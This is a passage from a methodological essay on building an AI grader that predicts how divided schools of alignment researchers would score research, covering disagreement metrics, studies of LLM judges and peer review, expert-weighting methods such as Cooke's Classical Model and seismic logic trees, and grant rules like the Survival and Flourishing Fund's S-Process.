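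One dimension, on limited versus active government, is close to ordinary politics, so we would learn little about philosophy from a gain that came only from it. When Zheng and colleagues left it out, the other 13 still raised accuracy by 10.1 points. Some of those 13 may also be proxies for politics, since conservative and liberal judges tend to differ on how to read the constitution.

The models may also have relied on memorized outcomes, since their training data probably covered these cases and judges, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. A model that had memorized who won could use the profile only to guess whether the judge was in the majority. That could not happen with new alignment papers, because no verdicts on them exist yet. The profiles also came from each judge's own opinions, often many of them, rather than from a label such as "textualist". The benchmark is therefore evidence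 for giving a grader a detailed record of a person's assumptions, but only weak evidence for giving it the name of a school.

An alignment researcher's answers to the dividing questions would make a similar profile. The builder could put the answers in the prompt with the researcher's past ratings and check whether predictions are better than with the ratings alone.

### What the grader could report

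For the deception paper, a useful output would first state what both schools accept, such as that the trained model deceived its users less often than the untrained one. It would then describe where the schools disagree.

| | Carry-over school | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted verdict | 7.7 | 2.7 |
| Range of members' scores | 7 to 8 | 2 to 3 |
| Raters behind the prediction | 3 | 3 |
| Assumption it rests on | The effect will persist in far more capable systems | The effect will disappear in far more capable systems |
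| Probability that the effect persists | 94% | 11% |
| Evidence that would change the verdict | The effect shrinks steadily as the models get larger | The effect holds in much larger models, even for lies that the training could not detect |

The probabilities follow from the conditional scores that raters give. Suppose again that everyone would give the paper an 8 if the effect persists and a 2 if it doesn't. A rater who thinks it persists with probability P, and who scores papers by their expected value, would then give

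8P + 2(1 − P)

This equals 7.7 when P is 94% and 2.7 when P is 11%.

The parts of this output need different training data. The verdicts and ranges come from the ratings, and the probabilities come from the conditional questions. The grader should choose the assumption from the list of dividing questions, because free descriptions would be hard to compare between papers. Only the evidence has to be free text, which the grader can learn to write from the raters' statements of what would change their scores. Members of each school should check a sample of what it writes.

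Language models readily produce plausible explanations that are unrelated to how they reached a score. To guard against this, the builder can have the grader predict a school's verdict directly and also calculate it from the probability and the conditional scores. If the two results are far apart, the named assumption does not explain the verdict, and the grader should leave that line blank.

It should also leave the line blank for the confusing paper. That paper's scores range from 2 to 8 in one school and 3 to 8 in the other, so the output should report that the schools do not explain the disagreement.

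## Testing whether the predicted disagreement is real

A prediction about the experts can be wrong even when nobody knows how good the paper is. If the grader predicts that sceptics will give the deception paper a 2.7 and real sceptics give it a 6, the prediction is wrong. The builder can therefore keep some of the experts' ratings out of training and measure how far the grader's predictions are from them.

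### Measuring the distance from real ratings

Comparing averages is not enough to test whether a grader predicts disagreement. The six raters gave the deception paper 8, 7, 8, 3, 2 and 3, so a grader that gives every paper a 5 misses their mean by 0.17, even though every rater's score is at least two points away from 5.

Better measures compare whole distributions. Let p(k) be the share of raters who gave score k, and q(k) the probability that the grader assigned to it. Cross-entropy, the quantity that training usually lowers, is

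−Σ p(k) log q(k)

Cross-entropy becomes infinite if the grader gives zero probability to a score that a rater gave, so a grader should leave a little probability on every score. The lowest possible cross-entropy depends on how much the raters disagree. It is 0 for a unanimous panel and 1.33 for the deception paper, so averages from different sets of papers are hard to compare.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their midpoint, m(k) = (p(k) + q(k))/2:

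JS = ½ Σ p(k) log₂(p(k)/m(k)) + ½ Σ q(k) log₂(q(k)/m(k))

It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if the two distributions have no score in common. The Wasserstein distance, the average number of points by which probability has to move, also takes the order of the scores into account. If P(k) and Q(k) are the shares at or below k, it is

W = Σ |P(k) − Q(k)|

For the grader that always predicts 5, this is the raters' average distance from 5, which is (3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2)/6 = 2.5.

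| Prediction for the deception paper | Error in the mean | Cross-entropy | Jensen–Shannon | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on 5 | 0.17 | infinite | 1 | 2.50 |
| Half on 4, half on 9 | 1.33 | infinite | 1 | 1.33 |
| Half on 3, half on 8 | 0.33 | infinite | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| The same probability on all ten scores | 0.67 | 2.30 | 0.41 | 1.07 |
| The raters' real distribution | 0 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 |

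Under the Jensen–Shannon divergence, predicted peaks at 4 and 9 score no better than a single peak at 5. Under the Wasserstein distance, the two-peak prediction scores better than the single peak because its peaks are nearly right, but the flat prediction scores better still. Every test therefore needs a baseline prediction made without any information about the paper.

With few raters, the Wasserstein distance can also favor a grader that wrongly predicts unanimity. Suppose 80% of a school would give a paper an 8 and the rest a 3, and three random members rate it. A grader that predicts the true 80–20 split will be off by 1.02 points on average, while one that predicts an 8 from everybody will be off by 1.00. With six raters, the true split does better, with an average error of 0.66 against 1.00 for the unanimous prediction. Cross-entropy doesn't have this flaw, because the true distribution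 gets the best average score however small the panel is. The builder should therefore rely on cross-entropy for works with three raters per school, and keep the Wasserstein distance for works with many ratings.

All of these measures ignore who gave which score. Error per rater takes this into account by having the grader predict a score for each rater, then averaging the differences between the predicted and real scores. Suppose a grader predicts 3 for everyone in the carry-over school and 8 for every sceptic. For the deception paper, its predicted spread of scores is nearly right if you ignore who gave them, with a Wasserstein distance of 0.33, but its error per rater is 5 points.

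No grader can eliminate this error, because raters don't always give the same paper the same score. If a researcher's two scores for the same paper differ by one point on average, and the variation follows a bell curve, even a grader that perfectly predicted the researcher's typical score for every paper would be off by about 0.7 points on average.

### What the LeWiDi competition found

The largest public comparison of such predictions is a competition called Learning With Disagreements. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports its third edition, in which 15 teams submitted predictions. One task was to predict the spread of labels for each text, and the other was to predict each rater's label. The baseline gave every text the most frequent distribution or label in the training data. The table shows the errors of the baseline and the best team.

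| Dataset | Raters | Spread: baseline, best | Individual raters: baseline, best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, scored 1 to 6 | 872 | 1.170, 0.746 | 0.239, 0.156 |
| Irony, yes or no | 506 | 0.518, 0.422 | 0.316, 0.289 |
| Paraphrases, scored −5 to 5 | 4 | 3.231, 0.983 | 0.362, 0.080 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 4 | 0.595, 0.233 | 0.345, 0.124 |

For the two datasets with numerical scores, the spread columns give the Wasserstein distance, and the last column gives the error per rater as a fraction of the scale, so an error of 0.080 on the paraphrases is 0.8 points. For the other two datasets, the organisers summed the differences between predicted and real shares, and calculated the proportion of wrong labels.

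Predicting individual raters was usually harder than predicting the spread of their ratings. The baseline came eighth in the overall ranking for spreads but fifth for individual raters. Both ranks are somewhat too high, because teams that skipped a dataset received the score of random guessing there. The difference was clearest for irony, where seven teams beat the baseline on the spread but only one did so significantly on individuals. Leonardelli and colleagues suspect that the large number of raters caused this. But the sarcasm data have even more raters, with about 37 ratings from each compared with 186 in the irony data, and the best team still cut the error there by a third. Perhaps the yes-or-no answers for irony reveal less about a rater than the 1-to-6 scores for sarcasm.

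When there were only four raters and each had labelled hundreds of texts, the best teams improved on the baseline at least as much in predicting individual raters' labels as in predicting the spread of labels. Twenty alignment researchers with 70 ratings each would fall somewhere in between.

The three best teams predicted individual raters first and derived the spread from those predictions. This is some evidence that predicting individuals helps even when the user only wants an anonymous spread. However, Muscato and colleagues got worse spreads from separate classifiers than from a single model.

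The best systems on the two small datasets also used the raters' written explanations. A test of a research grader must hide the reasons experts gave for their scores on the test papers, because those reasons often reveal the scores. Every rater in the competition's test data also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show whether any system could predict how a new person would rate.

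### Whether language models find the minority's reading

Evidence from law is discouraging for a builder who hopes to get different opinions by asking many models to grade the same work. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three Thai bar examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 exam answers from 0 to 10. Each grader received the question, the official grading rules, a reference answer and the candidate's answer.

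Under the rules, a correct conclusion earns 7 to 8 points if the reasoning is good, but at most 1 if the reasoning is unusable. The rules don't cover answers that reach the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law, as three did. Examiner A found the omission fatal, while B and C thought the candidates had understood the point well enough.

| Average score | Three disputed answers | Other twelve answers |
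|---|---|---|
| Examiner A | 1.3 | 5.5 |
| Examiner B | 6.7 | 6.3 |
| Examiner C | 7.2 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.8 | 6.2 |

None of the 26 models reproduced A's reading. On the disputed answers, 22 averaged 5 or more and three averaged between 4.5 and 4.9. Only GPT-5.4 Nano's scores (1, 0.5 and 5.5) were close to A's. But across all 15 answers its scores hardly correlated with A's (0.22), so the match may be luck. The three models studied most closely all pointed out the missing section that A had noticed, but their scores gave it a different weight than A's did.

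The same three models agreed with each other far more than the examiners did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77 against 0.36. Without the disputed answers, the figures are 0.79 for the models and 0.73 for the examiners, so most of the models' advantage came from missing one side of a dispute. Picking a judge by its agreement with the panel's average makes this worse, because a model that graded like A would agree less with the average and be rejected. LMCA scores models by their correlation with the average expert, so choosing a grader by that score could have the same effect.

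The study is small, and its three disputed answers all depend on one question of interpretation. Only one examiner, A, held the minority reading, so it could be a personal habit, though A was less than a point stricter than B and C on the other answers. More importantly, the models gave their own grades and were not asked to predict A's. A model that would never grade like A might still predict A well after seeing some of A's past grades. So the result is evidence against substituting a panel of AI judges for a divided panel of experts, but much weaker evidence against a grader that learns each school's ratings.

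How the builder asks the question can also affect how often a model reports disagreement. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models on questions that divide people, such as whether a large social circle is better than a few close friends. The models often chose the option "debatable" when they answered directly, but they usually picked a winner when they compared two short texts arguing opposite sides, even though they could declare a tie. On matters of taste, the share of neutral verdicts was 72 to 96 percentage points lower in the comparisons.

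A judge can pick a winner without taking a side, because one text may be better argued. But in a further test with debates, the share of ties depended mostly on which model was judging. GPT-4o declared a tie in 33% to 40% of debates and Claude 3.5 Haiku in 8% to 11%, whichever model had written the arguments. A tie is therefore weak evidence that people would disagree, and the builder should ask directly how experts would split.

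### Whether reasoning helps

In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested whether working through both sides of an issue helps a model predict how people will disagree when labelling hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot answers. They compared ordinary chat models with DeepSeek-R1 models of the same sizes, which had learned to reason at length from tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Each model estimated what share of people would choose a given label.

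On items where at least a third of the raters disagreed with the majority, the R1 models made the better estimate in only 18% of comparisons. Making them reason for longer did not reliably help. Ordinary chat models' estimates improved in 70% of comparisons when they reasoned step by step before answering, so reasoning itself was probably not the problem. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which the two kinds of model disagreed. They found that the R1 models' responses usually relied on the assumption that everybody would apply the guidelines the same way, while the chat models' responses took people's different backgrounds into account.

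All the prompted models did poorly on these divided items. Because the minority share was always between a third and a half, guessing 50% every time would have been off by at most 17 percentage points. Averaged over model sizes, the models were off by 19 to 29 points, depending on the dataset and the prompt. The comparison slightly favors the constant guess, which works only if somebody already knows which items are divided.

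Ni and colleagues also trained small models on thousands of human labels, and these often did better than the large ones. On hate speech, one small model learned which posts divide people, with a correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.46 for the best large model. Another, ModernBERT, was only 9 points off on divided chatbot answers, but on a random sample of answers, its predicted disagreement had no correlation with the real disagreement (0.003). It had probably learned to predict a nearly even split for every answer. A test should therefore include papers on which experts agree, because otherwise a grader that predicts disagreement on every paper will score well.

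Work from 2026 mostly confirms these results. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of the written reasoning from the model's existing tendencies. The reasoning largely determined the top answer, but the rest of the distribution came mainly from those tendencies. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) reports the gap its title describes.

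Some newer evidence is more favourable. Zheng and colleagues found that current models are less certain about legal philosophy questions on which people agree less, although they often answered "unknown" where a person took a side. Such a model can identify a difficult question, but an "unknown" does not show which positions people hold.

Low accuracy on contested items can also mislead. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), an AI judge rating chatbot replies on a graded scale scored 0.63 when all five human raters agreed and 0.34 when no answer had a majority. The human raters' score also fell, from 1.00 to 0.47. When people split, nobody can match a single label well, so the judge's drop is weak evidence about whether it could have predicted the split.

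### How AI and human review scores differ

Peer review is the closest large source of data on how models judge research. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) had three models review 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. A third of the papers had been rejected, a third accepted as posters and a third chosen for talks, which are a greater honour.

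| Median score | Rejected | Poster | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers (average per paper) | 4.0 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models gave higher scores to accepted papers than to rejected ones, but none distinguished posters from talks. The models also never used the ends of the scale, while human scores ran from 0 to 10. However, the comparison favours the human reviewers because the conference bases its decisions partly on their scores. Averaging several reviewers' scores also removes noise that a single AI review still contains.

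Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026), in *PRAIB*, compared 11,000 AI reviews of 1,000 conference papers with the human reviews. The AI ratings were higher and varied less, but GPT-5 agreed with the human reviewers about as well as they agreed with each other (for ICLR, an alpha of 0.36 against 0.34). These findings are compatible because a model that always gives a typical reviewer's score will agree quite well with most reviewers but never match the one who objects.

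When Żurawicki and colleagues gave the other four models two different wordings of the prompt, each model's two sets of ratings showed almost no agreement or even negative agreement. A builder should run every test with several wordings, because a school's predicted verdict doesn't reflect the school if it changes with the wording.

These studies include models as recent as GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude 4.7 Opus. Stronger models have come out since, so a builder should repeat the tests rather than assume the weaknesses remain. But in the Thai study, more capable models were no closer to the minority. Eight of the models also took the exam, and the best of them graded the disputed answers much like the worst.

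### Hiding papers, raters and topics

In the modest dataset costed earlier, all 20 researchers rated 25 core texts, so these make a natural test set. The builder hides every rating of these texts during training, because even one sceptic's score would help the grader guess the others. The texts should also be newer than the language model's training data. Otherwise the model may repeat a public argument about a paper instead of predicting the disagreement.

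For each text, the builder compares the predicted gap between the schools' average scores with the real gap. A grader that has learned only a stereotype will predict about the same gap for every experimental paper, so its predictions will hardly correlate with the real gaps. With 25 texts, a correlation below about 0.4 could easily be chance. A grader may also rank the gaps correctly but misjudge their size. If the real gap averages one point on papers where the grader predicts four, the grader exaggerates the dispute, and users will treat ordinary papers as highly contested. Predicted gaps that are always too small would be consistent with the models' tendency to favor the majority view.

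Hiding raters tests whether the grader has learned about a school or only about the people in it. The builder leaves out one researcher at a time, trains on the other 19, and predicts the missing person's scores from their school or their answers to the dividing questions. The grader fails if these predictions are no more accurate than the average of all raters' scores. It may then be able to predict the scores of the ten members of a school it was trained on, but not those of an eleventh.

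The possible improvement is often small, though. If two schools average 6 and 4, with a standard deviation of 2 within each, a grader that predicted the school's average for each new member would be off by 1.60 points on average, compared with 1.79 for a grader that predicted 5 for everyone. The builder should therefore look mainly at papers on which the schools are far apart, and pool the results for all 20 researchers.

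The hardest of these tests is to hide a whole topic, such as interpretability, and train on the rest. A school's assumptions should still predict its verdicts on the hidden topic. A grader that has only linked topics with scores will fall back on each school's usual score, or predict the same score for both schools. A grader could also fail by applying an assumption too crudely, for example by expecting a pessimist like Soares to oppose interpretability work. If the grader passes on new papers but fails on new topics, it is still usable, but only for the kinds of work the experts have rated.

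### A blind test by members of the school

Numbers can't show whether the school would give the reasons attached to a verdict. Automatic comparisons of text help only a little. *NovBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares the shares of positive, neutral and negative comments in AI and human assessments of novelty, but a review can match in tone and still raise the wrong objection. Żurawicki and colleagues checked how many of the weaknesses raised by human reviewers also appeared in the AI reviews. GPT-5 covered 93% of them, but it listed about ten weaknesses per paper, while the humans listed fewer than six. A list that long could include every school's favourite objection without showing which objection matters to which school.

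Members of the school can judge this better. They read a paper, a score and two or three reasons for the score, and decide whether one of them could have written that verdict. In 2011, the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a similar test for people, the "ideological Turing test", in which someone tries to state an opponent's views so well that the opponent's side mistakes them for one of its own.

The builder should mix four kinds of verdict:

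| Verdict shown to a sceptic | Expected reaction | What the opposite reaction would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| A real sceptic's verdict on this paper | Usually accepts | The school is less united than the builder thought |
| The grader's verdict for sceptics | Accepts about as often | The grader has learned a caricature |
| The grader's verdict for the other school | Usually rejects | The verdicts are too vague, or the schools agree on this paper |
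| The grader's verdict for sceptics on a similar paper | Usually rejects | The reasons are so generic that they fit any paper |

The last kind matters most for sceptics about current evidence, since a verdict like "3, because results on today's models won't carry over" would sound authentic for nearly any experiment. For this row, the builder should remove details that reveal which paper the verdict was about, such as a method's name.

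Experts often recognise AI-written text, so judges could identify the grader's verdicts by their style. To prevent this, one language model should rewrite all the verdicts, including the human ones, in the same style and at the same length, and the human authors should check that the rewrites preserve their meaning. No judge should see their own verdict.

Members of the other school should also take the test. If they find the grader's portrayal of a sceptic convincing but real sceptics don't, the grader has learned how opponents describe sceptics.

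A small panel can detect only large failures. Suppose ten sceptics each judge ten real verdicts and ten from the grader, and accept 85% of the real ones and 70% of the grader's. The 15-point difference has a standard error of about 6 points, and in practice the error would be larger because some judges accept nearly everything.

A grader can also pass the blind test and still predict badly. Sceptics might accept both a 2 and a 5 for the same paper if each came with sensible reasons, even though almost all of them would give it a 5 themselves. Only the hidden ratings show whether members of the school actually hold a verdict that the blind test can show they could hold.

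## Weighting the schools and acting on a divided verdict

Even if a grader predicted each school's verdict accurately, a funder or developer would still have to decide what to do with a paper that one school admires and another dismisses. The strongest objection to reporting such verdicts is that the share of experts who believe a claim doesn't tell us how likely it is to be true. If 80% of alignment researchers expect the method in the deception paper to work on far more capable systems, the probability that it will could still be higher or lower than 80%.

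### Why a share of experts is not a probability

The share depends on who works in the field. If a laboratory hires fifty people who expect evidence from current models to carry over, the share rises, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI. People who think experiments on current models are worthless are probably also less likely to take a job running them.

Researchers' opinions are not separate pieces of evidence either. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, each of ten researchers judges such claims correctly 60% of the time, and eight of them accept this one. If they judge independently, the odds in its favour are (0.6/0.4)^(8−2), or 11.4 to 1, a probability of 92%. But if the eight all rely on one argument, the other two rely on another, and both arguments are equally reliable, there is in effect one opinion on each side, and the probability is 50% even though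 80% of the researchers still accept the claim.

Giving a separate verdict for each school could also make a mistaken school look respectable for too long. A grader built in 1890 to assess physics papers would have needed a verdict for believers in the aether. If nobody had revised its list of schools, it would have kept giving that verdict long after physicists had dropped the idea, and some readers would have taken the school's inclusion as a sign that the view was still respectable.

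The objection is right about what a share means, and it is a reason not to treat the spread as the answer. The spread is still worth reporting, because it is evidence about what experts think and which assumption divides them, and readers can form their own view of that assumption. Suppose again that everyone would give the deception paper an 8 if its effect persists and a 2 if it doesn't. A reader who puts the chance that it persists at 30% should score the paper 3.8, however many experts disagree, but couldn't work that out from a single score of 5.2.

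A single score also hides weights. The 5.2 is the average with three raters from each school, and it would fall to about 4.3 with four sceptics and two raters from the other school. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) describe a related problem, "normative smuggling", in which a model replaces the user's criteria with its own and the result looks neutral. They also describe "interpretive lock-in", in which later systems reuse a model's first reading until it crowds out the others. A single score could therefore entrench a mistaken school more firmly than a list of verdicts would, because nobody would see the school's influence. However, their argument is about terms with several legitimate meanings, so it applies better to whether a paper is "promising" than to whether an effect will persist.

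The last reply is that weights can change as events test each school's predictions. If q_s is the probability that school s gave to what actually happened, its new weight is

w_s(new) = w_s · q_s / Σ_t w_t · q_t

Suppose two schools start with equal weights, and developers try the training method on the next generation of models. One school gave it a 90% chance of working, and the other, the sceptics, gave it 60%. If it works, the sceptics' weight falls from 50% to 40%, and after five such successes it is 12%. If the method fails the first time, the sceptics' weight rises to 80%.

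The sceptics could fairly object to being given less weight this way. Someone who expects a sharp left turn, as Soares does, may predict success on every generation until a sudden failure, so five successes on ordinary models are weak evidence on the question in dispute. The decisive test may also come too late. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* points out that nobody can deploy a misaligned superintelligence, watch the catastrophe and then correct the system. Updating the weights therefore works well for near-term forecasts but poorly for the assumptions that divide the schools most.

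### Headcount, equal weights and track record

The standard way to combine experts' probabilities is the linear opinion pool, a weighted average:

P = Σ_s w_s · P_s

The arithmetic is the same as for the mixture of verdicts, but P_s is now the probability that school s gives to a claim, and P is the pooled estimate of the probability that the claim is true. For the deception paper, one school gave a 94% probability that the effect persists and the other gave 11%, so the pooled estimate depends heavily on the weights.

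| Basis for the weights | Carry-over school; sceptics | Pooled probability | Score for the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount, if 80% of the field expects the effect to carry over | 0.8; 0.2 | 77% | 6.6 |
| Equal weights | 0.5; 0.5 | 53% | 5.2 |
| Track record, if the sceptics have forecast better | 0.3; 0.7 | 36% | 4.2 |

Weighting schools by headcount is the right way to predict how the whole field would vote. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) defines a group's weight as its share of a stated population, which may differ from question to question. Headcount has the defects already described when it is used to estimate what is true. Fleisig and colleagues add that a plain average ignores differences in how well informed people are.

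Equal weights prevent a school from gaining influence by recruiting, but they let whoever draws up the list of schools change the result. Some sceptics might doubt the deception paper because they expect a sudden jump in abilities, and others because they think a capable AI would behave well only during tests. Listing them as two schools instead of one raises the sceptics' combined weight from a half to two thirds and lowers the pooled probability from 53% to 39%, even though no one has changed their mind. Equal weights also give a school with one member as much influence as a school with forty.

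Other ways of pooling can erase the disagreement. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) gives the example of two probabilities, 0.01 and 0.99. Their ordinary average is 0.5, their geometric mean about 0.1 and their harmonic mean 0.02. Averaging experts' quantiles, such as their medians and 95% points, amounts to taking a harmonic mean of their distributions. Colson and Cooke cite an analysis of 33 expert panels in which a statistical test at the 5% level rejected this method's accuracy for 18.

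Suppose two schools are divided over a paper, and their verdicts form bell curves of the same width, centred on 7.7 and 2.7. If the curves are narrow, a linear pool keeps both peaks. A geometric pool and an average of quantiles both give a single peak at 5.2, a score that represents neither school.

### Cooke's method of weighting by test questions

Roger Cooke's method, also called the Classical Model, bases the weights on track record. It works as follows:

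1. The experts answer the questions of interest and also a set of calibration questions from their own field. They don't know the answers to the calibration questions, but the analysts know them or will learn them.
2. For each question, an expert typically gives three values. The expert thinks the true answer has a 5% chance of lying below the lowest value, a 50% chance of lying below the middle one and a 95% chance of lying below the highest.
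3. The analysts count how many true answers fall into each of the four ranges between and beyond these values. In the long run, the shares should be 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.
4. They calculate a score for statistical accuracy and another for information, which is higher when an expert's ranges are narrower.
5. They multiply the two scores. An expert's weight is proportional to the product, but experts whose accuracy falls below a cutoff get no weight.

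With N calibration questions, observed shares s_i and expected shares p_i, the accuracy score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom is at least

2N · Σ_i s_i · ln(s_i / p_i)

A low score means an expert whose stated probabilities were right would rarely do this badly by chance. The table shows two invented experts with ten calibration questions each, before any cutoff.

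| Expert | True answers in the four ranges | Accuracy | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 1 | 99.5% |
| Overconfident | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2 | 0.5% |

The overconfident expert's answers are twice as informative, but their ranges contain only four of the ten true values when they should contain nine, so this expert gets almost no weight.

*Expert Elicitation* reports that fewer than a third of individual experts were statistically accurate on such questions across 33 applications of the method. The differences between experts also seem to last. *Expert Forecasting with and without Uncertainty Quantification and Weighting* compared real panels with panels whose members had been scrambled at random, and chance could not explain how much the real experts differed.

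Colson and Cooke tested whether the weights also help on new questions by setting them with 80% of each study's calibration questions and testing them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights on the product of accuracy and information in 26 of 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. The gain came from narrower predictions. The weighted combination was about twice as informative as the equal-weight one but only about 75% as accurate, so a user who mainly fears overconfidence might still prefer equal weights. The evaluation is also not independent, because Cooke invented the method.

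Asking experts for distributions may matter more than weighting them. *Expert Forecasting with and without Uncertainty Quantification and Weighting* uses a plain average of the experts' medians as its baseline. Combining their full distributions with equal weights and taking the median improved on this by 46%, and weighting the experts by performance raised the improvement to 65%. This is another reason to ask alignment researchers for probabilities as well as scores.

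Hanea and Nane acknowledge in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* that the method requires a lot of work. A track record can also be measured in more than one way. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment (2025)* applied five accuracy measures to 6,864 estimates from 49 studies and found that the measures behave differently.

For alignment research, the calibration questions could cover experiments that are still running. Researchers could predict, for instance, what share of planted lies a detector will catch in the next model. Their records would be a good basis for weighting forecasts of similar experiments, but a much weaker one for weighting views on superintelligence, for the same reason that five successes on ordinary models should not count heavily against the sceptics. On superintelligence, it is safer to show how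 the verdict changes with the weights than to settle on one set.

### How earthquake analysts keep rival models

Earthquake hazard analysts have combined rival expert models with explicit weights for decades. Engineers need to know how often strong shaking will hit a site, but seismologists disagree about how large an earthquake a fault can produce and how quickly shaking weakens with distance. Strong earthquakes are too rare at most sites to settle these questions soon. Analysts draw a logic tree, in which every disputed question is a fork and every defensible answer is a branch with a weight. They calculate the hazard for each path through the tree and multiply the weights along the path to get that path's weight.

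In an invented example, a magnitude of 7.0 has weight 0.7 and a magnitude of 7.5 has weight 0.3. Shaking model A has weight 0.6 and model B has weight 0.4.

| Largest earthquake | Shaking model | Weight of the path | Damaging events per 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | A | 0.42 | 2 |
| 7.0 | B | 0.28 | 5 |
| 7.5 | A | 0.18 | 4 |
| 7.5 | B | 0.12 | 20 |

The weighted mean is 5.4 events per 10,000 years and the median is 4. Real trees are much bigger. UCERF3, a 2013 earthquake forecast for California, has 1,440 paths. Analysts can report the mean and the range of results, and trace which forks cause most of the spread.

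A weighted average can depend mostly on one extreme opinion even when the weights look fair. In the example, the last path has only 12% of the weight but contributes 45% of the mean. In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory asked five experts for models of ground shaking at nuclear sites in the eastern United States. One expert's model predicted much stronger shaking than the others did, and at many sites it largely determined the mean.

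The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, which reviewed these methods for US agencies and the power industry, responded in 1997 by separating proponents, who defend their own model, from evaluators, who must consider all the models and set weights that reflect what the informed technical community thinks. A research grader could divide the work the same way, with members of each school explaining its assumptions and a mixed panel setting the default weights.

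Each fork in a logic tree is a question that divides the schools, which suggests weighting the answers to these questions instead of the schools themselves. This would accommodate a researcher who agrees with the sceptics about sudden jumps but not about AI-written research, and the weights would stay the same if a school split in two. Users could enter their own probabilities for each question and see the resulting verdict.

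The objection from truth still applies to logic trees. Seismologists disagree about whether a weight is the probability that a model is right. If it is, the models have to exclude each other and cover every possibility, but real models are all approximations and often share data. Seismologists can also keep checking and revising their models against new recordings of smaller earthquakes, which gives them an advantage over alignment researchers.

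### One set of scores, three decisions

Agreeing on the weights does not settle what to fund. In the following example, two schools score three proposals, and School 1 has 60% of the weight.

| Proposal | School 1 | School 2 | Weighted average | Lower verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 3 | 6.0 | 3 |
| Y | 6 | 5 | 5.6 | 5 |
| Z | 2 | 9 | 4.8 | 2 |

A funder who goes by the weighted average picks X. A cautious funder who compares the proposals by their worst verdicts picks Y. If each school may choose one proposal, X and Z get the money.

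The last rule funds two proposals, so a fairer comparison gives every funder two grants. Ranking by the average verdict and ranking by the lower verdict then both select X and Y. Letting the schools choose still selects X and Z. School 2 gives X and Z a total of 12 points, compared with 8 for X and Y, while School 1 gives them 10, compared with 14.

The average is also very sensitive to the weights. If School 1 has weight w, the averages for X, Y and Z are 3 + 5w, 5 + w and 9 − 7w. All three equal 5.5 when w is one half. Above that, X has the highest average, and below it, Z does. Y never wins outright, although it is the only proposal that neither school scores below 5. Changing School 1's weight from 49% to 51% would switch the choice from Z to X, the two most divisive proposals. Any report of a weighted average should therefore state how far the weights would have to move to change the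 choice, as jury learning does for its seats.

The best rule depends on the decision. The average makes sense if the weights are sincere estimates of the probability that each school is right and the scores measure how much good a proposal would do if that school is right, because the average is then the proposal's expected value.

The lower verdict suits decisions where a mistake would be very harmful, such as whether a safety argument is good enough to release a dangerous model. But it ignores the weights and lets one school block everything, so a school that gives low scores to all work will decide most cases.

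Letting each school choose some of the grants suits a funder who makes many grants and wants some to be useful whichever school turns out to be right.

### How one fund lets its advisers disagree

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to the investor Jaan Tallinn and has supported many AI safety groups, uses a rule close to the last one. As the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes it, the "S-Process", short for simulation process, had these steps:

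1. Several advisers, called recommenders, state for each application how much good additional money would do.
2. A program goes through the recommenders in turn and assigns money according to each one's own estimates.
3. The recommenders vote on what to discuss, talk through their differences and revise their estimates, and the program recalculates the grants.
4. The funders decide how far to defer to each recommender and can adjust the final amounts.

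The fund aims to favour applications that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund", and warns that the results do not represent the group's average opinion. Recommenders can publicly dissociate themselves from a grant, which the announcement then marks with an asterisk. Nobody did so in that round.

The 2025 round also used an average. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), it had twelve human recommenders in three tracks, and a simulated "mean recommender" that gave each of them equal influence. The table shows how much each source recommended for three AI safety organisations.

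| Organisation | Main track (6 people) | Freedom track (3) | Fairness track (3) | Mean recommender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIBBSS | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 |
| FAR AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 |

These figures are amounts of money rather than ratings. A further dollar will usually do less good for an application that already has a large grant, so a $0 from the mean recommender doesn't show that the average opinion of PIBBSS was low. The figures do show how much the rule can matter. About a third of the listed grants came from a single track, with nothing from the other two or from the mean recommender. The mean recommender accounted for only $3.6 million of the $34.3 million total.

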